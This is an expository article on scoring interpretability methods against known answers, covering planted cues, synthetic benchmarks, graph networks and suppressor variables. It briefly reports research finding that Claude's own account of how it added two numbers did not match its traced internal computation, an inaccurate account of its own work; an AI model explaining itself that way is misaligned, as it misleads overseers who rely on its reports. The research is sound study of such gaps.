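# Ground-Truth Evaluation of Interpretability Methods: Scoring Explanations Against Known Answers

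## What it means to score an explanation against a known answer

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model gave the output it gave. Two methods can produce different explanations for the same output, and it is seldom obvious which to believe. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), for example, researchers asked the company's language model, Claude, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. The researchers also traced the computation inside the model and found that it had instead used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

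The tracing is based on the model's internals, but it also rests on assumptions. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute that imitates it, then follows the steps through the substitute. Anthropic warns that even on short prompts this captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Without a separate record of how Claude added the two numbers, nobody can mark either account right or wrong.

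Ground-truth evaluation uses cases where researchers already know the reason for a model's output, independently of the explanation being tested. They write down this reason, called the ground truth, as a reference answer and score each method's explanation against it. The reference answer may be a set of input features, a group of internal components, an intermediate result or a rule.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

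*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work on language models had often conflated the two. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is very plausible because most people would do the sum that way, but that isn't evidence that Claude did.

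Explanations are commonly evaluated by asking people to highlight the words that justify a label, then checking whether the method picks out the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg object that this measures only plausibility. Annotators can mark the words a model ought to rely on, but if they could also tell which words it does rely on, the method would be unnecessary. Human reasons for the right answer are also no guide when the model gets the answer wrong, and wrong answers need explaining at least as much. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise uses agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility, and found a trade-off between that agreement and performance on a standard test of faithfulness for one kind of highlight explanation.

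Testing whether explanations help people do a job does not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could take sensible-looking highlights as a sign that the answer was good, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

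*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) applied one heat-map method, Grad-CAM, to three chest X-ray classifiers that predicted about equally well, and compared the maps with regions defined by human perception. For one lung condition, the hit rate was 0.11 on the first classifier, 0.58 on the second and 0.03 on the third. The explanation method was the same throughout, so the differences came from the classifiers. A low score of this sort may mean that the method is bad, or that the method is good but the model relies on the wrong part of the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for any explanation that surprises its reader, since either the method failed or it correctly exposed a fault in the model.

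### The methods under test

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) or its gradients (how much the output changes when a number feeding into it changes slightly).

Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its importance to the output. It comes in black-box and white-box forms. Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task.

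The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, producing a ranking of possible next words. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), an accurate probe proves that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that represent activations as combinations of a few patterns from a very large set. Sparse autoencoders can extract millions of these patterns without human labels, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

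Two further families produce ordinary prose. In written self-explanations, the model accounts for its own answer, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The second family consists of newer tools that turn activations into text, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that part of the motivation is that interpreting the output of earlier tools still takes a trained researcher. Prose is easier to read but also easier to find convincing, so readers are most likely to mistake plausibility for faithfulness with these two families.

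### Interventions

Several of these methods detect only what correlates with an output. To learn what causes it, researchers intervene by replacing some activations during a run and checking whether the output changes.

A toy network has two inputs. One internal unit computes their sum, another computes their product, and the output is twice the sum. Inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of 7, a product of 12 and an output of 14. Inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of 3, a product of 2 and an output of 6. If we run the network on 3 and 4 again but overwrite the sum unit with 3, its value from the other run, the output drops from 14 to 6. If we instead overwrite the product unit with 2, its value from the other run, the output stays at 14. The output therefore depends on the sum unit and not on the product unit, although a probe would read the product from that unit without error.

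In language models this operation is called activation patching. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes it as running a model on one prompt while replacing one component's activation with the activation it had on an altered prompt. Anthropic did something similar after asking Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude answered Austin, but when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had been identifying the state first and then its capital.

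Researchers can intervene on the input too. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, give the usual formula for the importance of a part S of an input x:

importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

If removing a word from a sentence lowers a classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the word's importance is 0.6. However, this formula can miss words that matter. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two words is present and 0 otherwise, and a sentence contains both. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, so each gets an importance of 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output depends entirely on those two words. With natural data, removing part of a sentence or picture may also produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data.

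The same two-word model shows why testing faithfulness by intervention is not enough. One popular measure, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words and measures how far the model's score falls, with a small fall being good. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the highlighted words, and a large fall is good. An explanation that highlights one of the two words produces no fall either way, so it gets the best possible mark on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that these measures, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that researchers must justify their choice of measure by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Where a known answer is available, it offers another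 way to resolve the disagreement.

### Where the known answer comes from

The most direct way to get a known answer is to set a network's weights so that it carries out a known program, or to use a model so simple that its formula is already the explanation. If f = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the inputs are 3 and 1, the first input contributes 6 and the second contributes 5, and these are the reference answer for any attribution. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) lists as an advantage of this approach that the reference answer comes from the model itself. However, researchers developed explanation methods for opaque models, and a good score on a two-term formula is weak evidence that a method works on a network with billions of weights.

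Researchers can instead train a known rule into an ordinary network. They can plant a cue in the training data that gives away the label, or they can teach a whole decision procedure. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, training hidden decision rules into 720 language models. A model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, so that researchers can test methods on it, is called a model organism. It keeps the messiness of a real trained network, but researchers know for certain only what they taught it and still have to establish what it learned.

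The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and design a task that can be solved in only one way. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) starts from a reading-comprehension dataset in which only some passages contain the answer to the question, and changes the task to deciding whether a passage contains it. When the model correctly answers yes, its explanation is scored against the sentence that contains the answer, so no human has to annotate anything.

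Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, and only the latter are ground truth for an explanation of the model. Building the mechanism into the weights establishes directly which features influence the prediction. Training a model on a known rule, or designing a task, establishes which features determine the label, and the evaluator must then argue that the same features influence the prediction.

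### From the right output to the right reason

The argument is that because the model gives the right output, it used the intended reason, so an explanation that names a different reason is wrong.

The first "therefore" is the weak point. Barez and colleagues note that two models may produce the same outputs from the same inputs in radically different ways, one by a robust procedure and the other by a shortcut that reaches the correct output without the reasoning the task's designer intended.

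Graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked points such as molecules, provide unusually clear examples. In the Tree-Cycles benchmark, as Himmelhuber (2021) describes it, the designers attached 80 rings of six nodes to a branching tree, and a model has to identify which nodes belong to a ring. The reference answer is the ring. But nearly every node in the tree has either one connection or three, while most ring nodes have two. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a network made of decision trees, whose reasons can be read directly. That network recognised ring nodes by checking whether their neighbours had two connections, so it did not need to detect a ring. On another task, in which every graph contained either a house shape or a ring, the network learned to recognise only the house and classified everything else as a ring.

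On that second task, a faithful method given a graph with a ring should report that nothing in the ring counted towards the prediction. That answer is marked wrong because the answer key lists the ring. A method that ignores the model and outlines any loop it finds is marked correct. This can greatly affect how methods rank. If a benchmark has 100 cases and the model took a shortcut in 30 of them, a perfectly faithful method scores 70, while a method that always repeats the designer's intended reason scores 100.

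Shortcuts are one of several ways this can go wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises pitfalls from earlier work on graph networks. Part of a planted shape may be enough to give the right output, so the model need not use the rest. The model may also be too poorly trained to base its output on any sensible reason. Finally, the reference answer may be so easy to hit that naming the nearest nodes scores well. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that, in existing benchmarks, even a random node or edge could recover the reference answer.

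Before scoring any explanations, evaluators can check that the model relies on the answer sentence. Rychener and colleagues found that deleting this sentence reduced the model's confidence far more than deleting everything else. They needed this check because every passage in four of their five test sets contains the answer, so a model that always said yes would have been right every time on those sets. The reference answer is still incomplete for some questions, since the source dataset's creators had found that a single sentence was enough in 86.4 per cent of cases.

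*BAGEL* (2022) took nodes that a graph network had classified wrongly, added decoy connections, and retrained the network. It scored explanations only for nodes that the retrained network classified correctly, because the changed decision was evidence that the network had used the decoys. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports how often each model obeyed a planted rule and scores explanations on the cases where the model followed it. Models with at least four billion parameters obeyed the rule between 88.4 and 96.5 per cent of the time.

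Such checks support some kinds of reference answer better than others. If a model outputs yes exactly when conditions A and B both hold, over every combination of inputs, then A and B affect its output and other inputs do not. The model might still compute its answer by testing A and then B, or by adding up evidence and comparing the total with a threshold, and behaviour alone cannot show which. A reference answer that specifies a circuit or an order of steps therefore needs much more evidence than one that lists the inputs that matter.

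Some researchers doubt that scoring explanations against a known answer is worthwhile at all. *Position* (2024) accepts it in highly controlled settings but argues that it can mislead elsewhere, partly because some decisions have several equally valid explanations. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same problem and proposes a measure that needs no reference answer. The two-word model above supports their objection, because a reference answer that lists both words would penalise an explanation that correctly says one was enough. Test designers can avoid this by making sure that each case has only one sufficient reason, or by accepting any of the valid ones. The objection still holds for deployed models whose reasons nobody knows, because neither solution is possible there.

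### How the marking works

Four scores do most of the work, and each suits a different form of answer.

For methods that rank parts of the input, precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked parts that belong to the reference answer. Suppose a sentence has ten words and the model relies on three of them. If a method's top three include two of the right words, its precision at 3 is 2/3, or 0.67. Picking words at random would give 0.3 on average, which is the baseline for comparison. What the score measures depends on the reference answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* also computes precision against words that people had highlighted, and rightly reports the result as plausibility.

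The F1 score is for methods that return a set. It combines precision, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the method found. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the true rule uses age, income and debt, and an explanation names age, income, postcode and job. Two of its four items are correct, so precision is 0.5. It found two of the three true items, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Naming every field would raise recall to 1 but lower precision. Zhong and colleagues point out that naming the right fields takes much less information than recovering the exact thresholds, so an explanation can have a high F1 and still describe the rule poorly.

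The area under the ROC curve is for methods that score every component but set no cutoff between true and false ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true component scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true components score 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the true component scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

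Held-out prediction accuracy measures how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's decisions on unseen cases. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which follows the procedure from *Pando*, one language model receives ten of the tested model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, then writes a rule. A second language model applies that rule to 90 unseen cases. If it predicts 72 of them correctly, the accuracy is 0.80. This figure means little without a black-box baseline, which is the accuracy reached from the tested model's inputs and outputs alone. If the ten decisions alone give 0.78, the tool has added two percentage points.

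A wrong rule can also have high accuracy. If all the expensive cars in the test set are red and none of the cheap ones are, a rule about colour will predict a model's purchases exactly as well as a rule about price.

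## Classifiers trained to rely on a planted cue

In planted-cue tests, researchers alter the training data to control which features predict the label. They add a cue that determines the label, train an ordinary classifier on the altered data and confirm that its predictions depend on the cue. They then check whether feature attribution methods rank the cue first.

The tests imitate a common fault in classifiers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as 3 out of 10. A developer would hope to catch this with an attribution method, but the methods disagree. In one review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in its sentence and another gave it the lowest.

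### Nonsense words in film reviews

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in short film reviews (the SST2 dataset), in film reviews about ten times as long, and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The cues were tokens (words or pieces of words) that appear nowhere in the original texts. The simplest cue was a single token that indicated the label. In the token-in-context cue, the token indicated the label only if a second token was also present. In the ordered-pair cue, two tokens had to be present, and their order determined the label.

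Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the ordered pair with the made-up words "zeroa" and "onea" in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a Google blog post about the same work. The positive review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If the review contains only "zeroa", it keeps its original positive label.

To make a planted example, the researchers drew a real text, chose the order of the two tokens at random, inserted them at random positions and set the label to match. These examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a strange word did not always signal a planted example.

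They then trained two models of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and tested both on new texts that all contained the cue. The tokens in these texts were in random order, so sentiment did not help the models. The models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent right on every such test, while those trained on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing. On ordinary texts, the planted cues lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three types of cue.

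This is about as strong as behavioural evidence can be for the single-token cue. It is weaker for the token-in-context cue because every test text contained both tokens, so a model that used only the label token would also have scored 100 per cent. The training texts with only one of the tokens should make this less likely, but a direct check would need test texts that contain the label token alone.

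### How the methods ranked the planted words

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of attribution method on two kinds of classifier, BERT (an early transformer language model) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text one token at a time). Both represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding.

Gradient L2 takes the gradient for each number in a token's embedding, squares these gradients, adds them up and takes the square root. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results. Suppose a token has the embedding (4, 3) and the gradients (3, −4). Gradient L2 gives it √(9 + 16) = 5, while Gradient × Input gives it 12 − 12 = 0. Gradient × Input therefore scores the token as irrelevant even though the output is sensitive to changes in its embedding.

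Integrated Gradients is meant for cases where a well-trained model's gradients have shrunk almost to zero. It starts from a blank version of the text, moves to the real one in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the real and blank embeddings. LIME makes many copies of the text with random tokens hidden, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which tokens are visible. The formula's weights are the token scores.

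For BERT on the short film reviews, with the ordered pair as the cue, Filippova and Ebert report a precision at 2 of 1.00 for Gradient L2, 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and 0.31 for Gradient × Input. Picking two tokens at random from a text of about 20 would give roughly 0.1. The fuller results of Bastings and colleagues for the short reviews show how much the ranking of methods depends on the model and the cue.

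| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

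On the ordered pair, the best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM, and vice versa. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry information directly past a layer, make its gradients less noisy. A method that succeeds on an easy cue may still do poorly on a harder one. On the LSTM, Gradient × Input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but its precision on the token-in-context cue was 0.76 for the short reviews and 0.35 for the long ones.

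Settings that might seem like details matter just as much. Averaging BERT's gradients for each token, instead of taking their length, cuts precision on the ordered pair from 1.00 to 0.42. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 when the blank text is made of BERT's mask token, but between 0.10 and 0.14 when it is made of padding. LIME's score on the token-in-context cue rises from 0.62 to 0.88 if it replaces words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token.

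Gradient L2 scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine BERT tests, and its lowest score was 0.87. Bastings and colleagues recommend it for finding simple combinations of tokens in BERT classifiers. These results warrant caution, partly because each comes from a single training run. Every text in the scored set also contained the cue, so a procedure that highlighted any made-up word would have scored 1.00 without using the model. And an explanation that highlights "zeroa" and "onea" gets full marks even though it doesn't show that their order matters.

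### Making the cue necessary

A classifier may not use a cue that predicts the label perfectly if the data contain other good evidence. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Most of its patients have cancer, so a classifier could learn to rely on the stamp, but it could also rely on the tumours. The researchers found the same problem in an earlier benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, in which dogs and birds each appeared against their own type of background. The benchmark's reference answer was the background alone, but a model could achieve high accuracy using the background, the animal or both, so its accuracy did not show which it relied on.

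To solve this, they first make the original evidence less reliable by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then add the cue according to the new labels. If r is 0.8, a model that relies only on the original evidence can expect to be right at most 80 per cent of the time, and if r is 0.5 it can do no better than chance. A model that reliably does better must be using the cue. With r at 0.5 and 200 test images, the probability that a model ignoring the cue gets at least 95 per cent right is below one in 10⁴⁰.

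The reference answer also has to allow for the absence of a cue as evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could classify an image as negative because the top edge has no watermark, and an explanation that highlighted that edge would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere a cue for either label could have appeared. They point out that earlier tests often accepted only the cue for the image's own class and so could have marked correct explanations wrong.

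The image tests used pairs of easily confused bird species, with r set to 0.5 and one class altered by blurring, a watermark, pixel noise or a change of brightness or hue. Of 100 models, 70 reached more than 95 per cent accuracy. These models depended almost entirely on the altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside it. None of the five methods consistently placed it there. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes by averaging over many combinations of parts. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP put an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there, compared with 40 per cent for a map of random scores.

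The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence caused the prediction. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although developers need the most help with hard-to-see ones.

Zhou and colleagues also raised r step by step so that the original evidence regained some of its usefulness. They compared the attributions with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average gain in accuracy over every order in which the features could be added. For a perfect model with r at 0.8, adding the cue first raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, and adding it second raises accuracy from at most 80 to 100 per cent. The cue's average gain is at least (50 + 20) ÷ 2 = 35 of the total 50 points, so it should get at least 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but its attribution to the cue fell as r rose only when the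 cue was a watermark. This result is less decisive than the one at r = 0.5, because a method with another definition of importance could reasonably divide the credit differently.

#### Decoy words

The same researchers also planted a cue in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier with an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each position in the text, reached over 97 per cent accuracy. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention.

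Attention weights are a poor guide to which words mattered here. One likely reason is that this network passes information between neighbouring words before applying the weights, so a word next to an article may carry the article's information.

In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, identical in form but useless for the task. Unlike the made-up words, the decoys can expose a method that merely recognises the type of word, because it will highlight both halves. When the first half carried the cue, the first model trained put its attention on the informative articles and none on the decoys, but ten more training runs did not reproduce this apparent success. Over all 11 runs, the informative articles got 15.9 per cent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Results from a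 single run, like those of Bastings and colleagues, could be misleading in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one component selects some words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. Without decoys, nearly all of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. With decoys, the version trained by reinforcement learning often missed informative articles and selected useless ones. The classifier received every selected word, but many had no influence on its answer.

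Zhou and colleagues assume that a feature unrelated to the label should get no credit in a high-performing model. This is reasonable for the decoy articles but false for suppressor features, which help a model cancel noise in other features even though they carry no information about the label by themselves.

### When the cue is a combination of objects

A planted word or watermark tests whether a method can find one cue. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) argues that this is too narrow, because a model may reason in complex ways even on a simple task. In the paper's example, a classifier that identifies baseball bats in photographs may infer the bat from a hitter and a glove rather than from the bat itself. A correct explanation would then highlight the hitter and the glove, and most existing tests would mark it wrong.

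Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of photographs. Each image may contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, in random places. The letter has three options (A, B or none) and each box has two, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers label the combinations according to a rule, train a network and test it on new images of each combination.

One simple rule sets the label to 1 if the large box is present. One complex rule requires both boxes. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

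The researchers compare images that differ in only one object to see whether the prediction changes, and they do this for all the relevant combinations. This check is stricter than overall accuracy and establishes which objects affect the output, which is enough here because the reference answer lists only objects.

Kim and colleagues counted a method as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. On the simple rules, most of the ten leading methods passed on average. The plain gradient and three related methods did not, although a version of the plain gradient had been the best method on BERT. Even the methods that passed did worse when the image contained irrelevant objects, because some of the attribution moved to them.

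Every method scored lower on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients and two other families of methods that had done well barely reached the threshold on average. Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP fell further. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects for any complex rule. In the sample images, Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object whichever rule the network had learned, so a user could not have told the rules apart. Networks with two larger architectures showed the same decline.

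The black background seems to have raised the methods' scores on these images. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball stadiums behind the same shapes, worst-case scores fell well below the threshold, even for the simple rules. They suggest treating SMERF scores as a rough upper bound on performance in more complicated settings. This is plausible, though a white box in front of a stadium is still very different from a natural photograph.

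SMERF handles missing evidence differently from Zhou and colleagues. If the rule requires both boxes and an image has only one, the label is 0 because a box is missing, and the reference answer for that image lists nothing to focus on. The objects appear in random places, so there is no patch of background where the missing box should have been. Heat maps are poorly suited to showing that a label depends on a missing object, however good the method that produces them.

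### Graph networks that bypass the planted pattern

Missing evidence causes even more trouble on graphs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes an argument by Faber and colleagues, from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), that a graph network can output one class by default and switch to the other only when it finds evidence for that class. The pattern planted in the default class then plays no part in the prediction, as with the network that recognised only houses.

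They also point out that some network architectures force the network to process parts of the graph outside the planted pattern, so even a perfect explainer cannot return only the pattern.

Faber and colleagues still recommended testing against known answers in synthetic data, and they built three new benchmarks, called infection, community and negative evidence, to avoid these pitfalls. *DT+GNN*, which Faber co-wrote, uses two of them to test its readable network of decision trees. It also shows that the problem extends beyond artificial graphs. On a real dataset of proteins, the readable network identified enzymes by counting how many parts of the protein had certain chemical structures, and it ignored how those parts were connected. An ordinary graph network may have learned something else, but a reference answer based on the connections would be unsafe without checking that the network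 uses them.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* presents ShapeGGen, which generates graphs with reference answers designed to be neither redundant nor trivially easy to match. Researchers still need to check that each trained network uses the planted pattern.

The older benchmarks are easy enough that personalised PageRank does well on them without using the network's predictions. It uses only the graph, ranking nodes by how closely they are connected to the node under examination. *GraphFramEx* (2022) compared explanation methods and found that PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure. The comparison scored explanations by how sufficient or necessary they were for the prediction, so PageRank did not succeed merely by matching a faulty answer key. The nodes that mattered were probably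 just the nearby ones, in which case the benchmarks could not distinguish a method that had analysed the network from one that had not.

More recent work has tried to make the graphs more realistic. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses molecules, on the grounds that synthetic graphs often lack real-world complexity and that existing real datasets with known explanations, such as MUTAG, are small and cover few tasks.

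*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) examines graph networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. It shows that many of them can make the best possible predictions while giving explanations unrelated to how they reached the label, and that most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this. This is a good reason to keep testing against known answers despite the faults that Faber and colleagues found.

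### From BERT to larger language models

BERT and the LSTM are tiny by current standards, so the rankings obtained on them are mainly of historical interest. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, ran a related test on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, using English grammar instead of a planted cue. In the sentence "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the singular "hasn't" agrees with "a niece", not with the nearer noun "senators". An attribution method that explains the choice of "hasn't" over "haven't" should therefore rank "a" or "niece" highly.

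Serrano compared Gradient × Input with Gradient L1, which sums the absolute values of a token's gradients and had performed as well as Gradient L2 on BERT. The score was the share of the preceding tokens a reader would have to check, in ranked order, before reaching a relevant one, so lower is better. On Llama 2, Gradient L1 scored 0.35 and Gradient × Input scored 0.54, against 0.53 for a random order. Results on Mistral were similar. On OLMo, neither method helped much: Gradient L1 scored 0.50, and Gradient × Input scored 0.54, the same as random.

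These sentences came from a standard grammar test and are deliberately odd in meaning. The models predicted them very poorly, so Serrano repeated the comparison with more natural sentences that the models had written themselves. On Llama 2, Gradient × Input improved to 0.35, close to Gradient L1's 0.34, while a random order scored 0.44. Much of the gap between the two methods had come from the odd sentences. Planted nonsense words raise a similar concern, although a classifier trained on thousands of examples of "zeroa" has at least had the chance to learn it.

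On OLMo, the ranking reversed for the natural sentences. Gradient × Input scored 0.43, close to the random order's 0.41, and Gradient L1 scored 0.52. A developer who followed the BERT recommendation on OLMo would have chosen a method that did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues instead recommend a dry run, in which developers train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it before they analyse the real model.

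## Small models whose function is fully known

The dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend requires certainty that a model uses a particular feature. This is easiest to establish when the model is small enough to write down as a formula or to search completely. Even then, researchers can disagree about the right explanation, either because they mean different things by "important feature" or because several descriptions fit the same computation equally well.

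### A useful feature that says nothing about the label

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) begins with a two-input classifier. The label is 1 or −1. The first input is the label plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best linear model subtracts the second input from the first, which recovers the label exactly.

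| Label | Noise | First input | Second input | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A model that classified by the sign of the first input would get the middle two rows wrong. The second input has the same distribution under both labels, so it cannot predict the label on its own. It is a suppressor, which helps only by cancelling the noise in the first input.

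*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Suppose the reading is 129, which is 44 points above 85. If the patient ate 10 units of carbohydrate, breakfast accounts for only 4 of those points, and diabetes is the likely explanation for the rest. If the patient ate 110 units, breakfast accounts for all 44. For a given reading, a good model therefore treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, although breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes.

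Most attribution methods assign importance to suppressors. In the table's example, the gradients are the model's weights, 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important. If we recorded the second input in units ten times as large, its values would shrink to a tenth and its weight would change to −10. Ranking the inputs by gradient size would then put the pure noise far above the only informative input. Deletion tests don't distinguish the two inputs any better. If the noise has a variance of 4, deleting the second input from the formula raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and deleting the first raises it to 5.

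Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. Most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor some importance. One exception, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the table's example, it gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

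### Used by the model or informative about the label

The model's formula is known, but the reference answer depends on what "important" means. If it means used by the model, the answer is both inputs, so the gradient is right and Pattern has missed one. If it means informative about the label, the answer is only the first input, so Pattern is right and the gradient has produced a false positive.

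The argument for the first meaning is that an explanation is supposed to be about the model. Someone who knew only about the first input would mispredict the output in the middle two rows, and an engineer who removed the second input as irrelevant would break the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. One of its examples is a loan model, where applicants want to know which changes would lower their predicted risk. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) quotes that paper's conclusion that being true to the model is best for most applications, and objects that this separates the model from the population it will affect.

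For the second meaning, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people take a highlighted feature to be related to the label. Their proposed minimum requirement, the statistical association property, is that a method may call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Without this requirement, an auditor could easily misread a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. If an aptitude test gives one group five extra points for reasons unrelated to job performance, a model can use group membership to subtract those points and correct the bias.

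Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In the first row of the table, changing only the second input from 3 to 5 changes the output from 1 to −1. But if the noise itself rises from 3 to 5, both inputs rise by 2 and the output stays at 1. The output therefore depends on the second input but not on the noise itself.

The first meaning is better for scoring explanations of a model. The edited input of 4 and 5 is an ordinary one, which the model would receive if the label were −1 and the noise were 5, and the model responds to it differently. Haufe and colleagues are still right that an auditor cannot tell from a list of used features what the model uses them for. They also accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs such a list.

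The statistical requirement can also miss features that matter only in combination. The logic gate XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, neither is associated with the output on its own, so checking features one at a time would miss both. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that one-at-a-time measures are insufficient for this reason. Ordinary statistics cannot distinguish an XOR input from a suppressor, because each is informative only once the other input is known.

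One solution is to measure how informative a feature is after setting the other features by intervention, instead of observing them. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose directly, the reading would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit. If someone sets one input of an XOR gate, the other still determines the output, so both get credit. This method requires researchers to know how the data arose, and for real data they seldom do.

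### Suppressors in images

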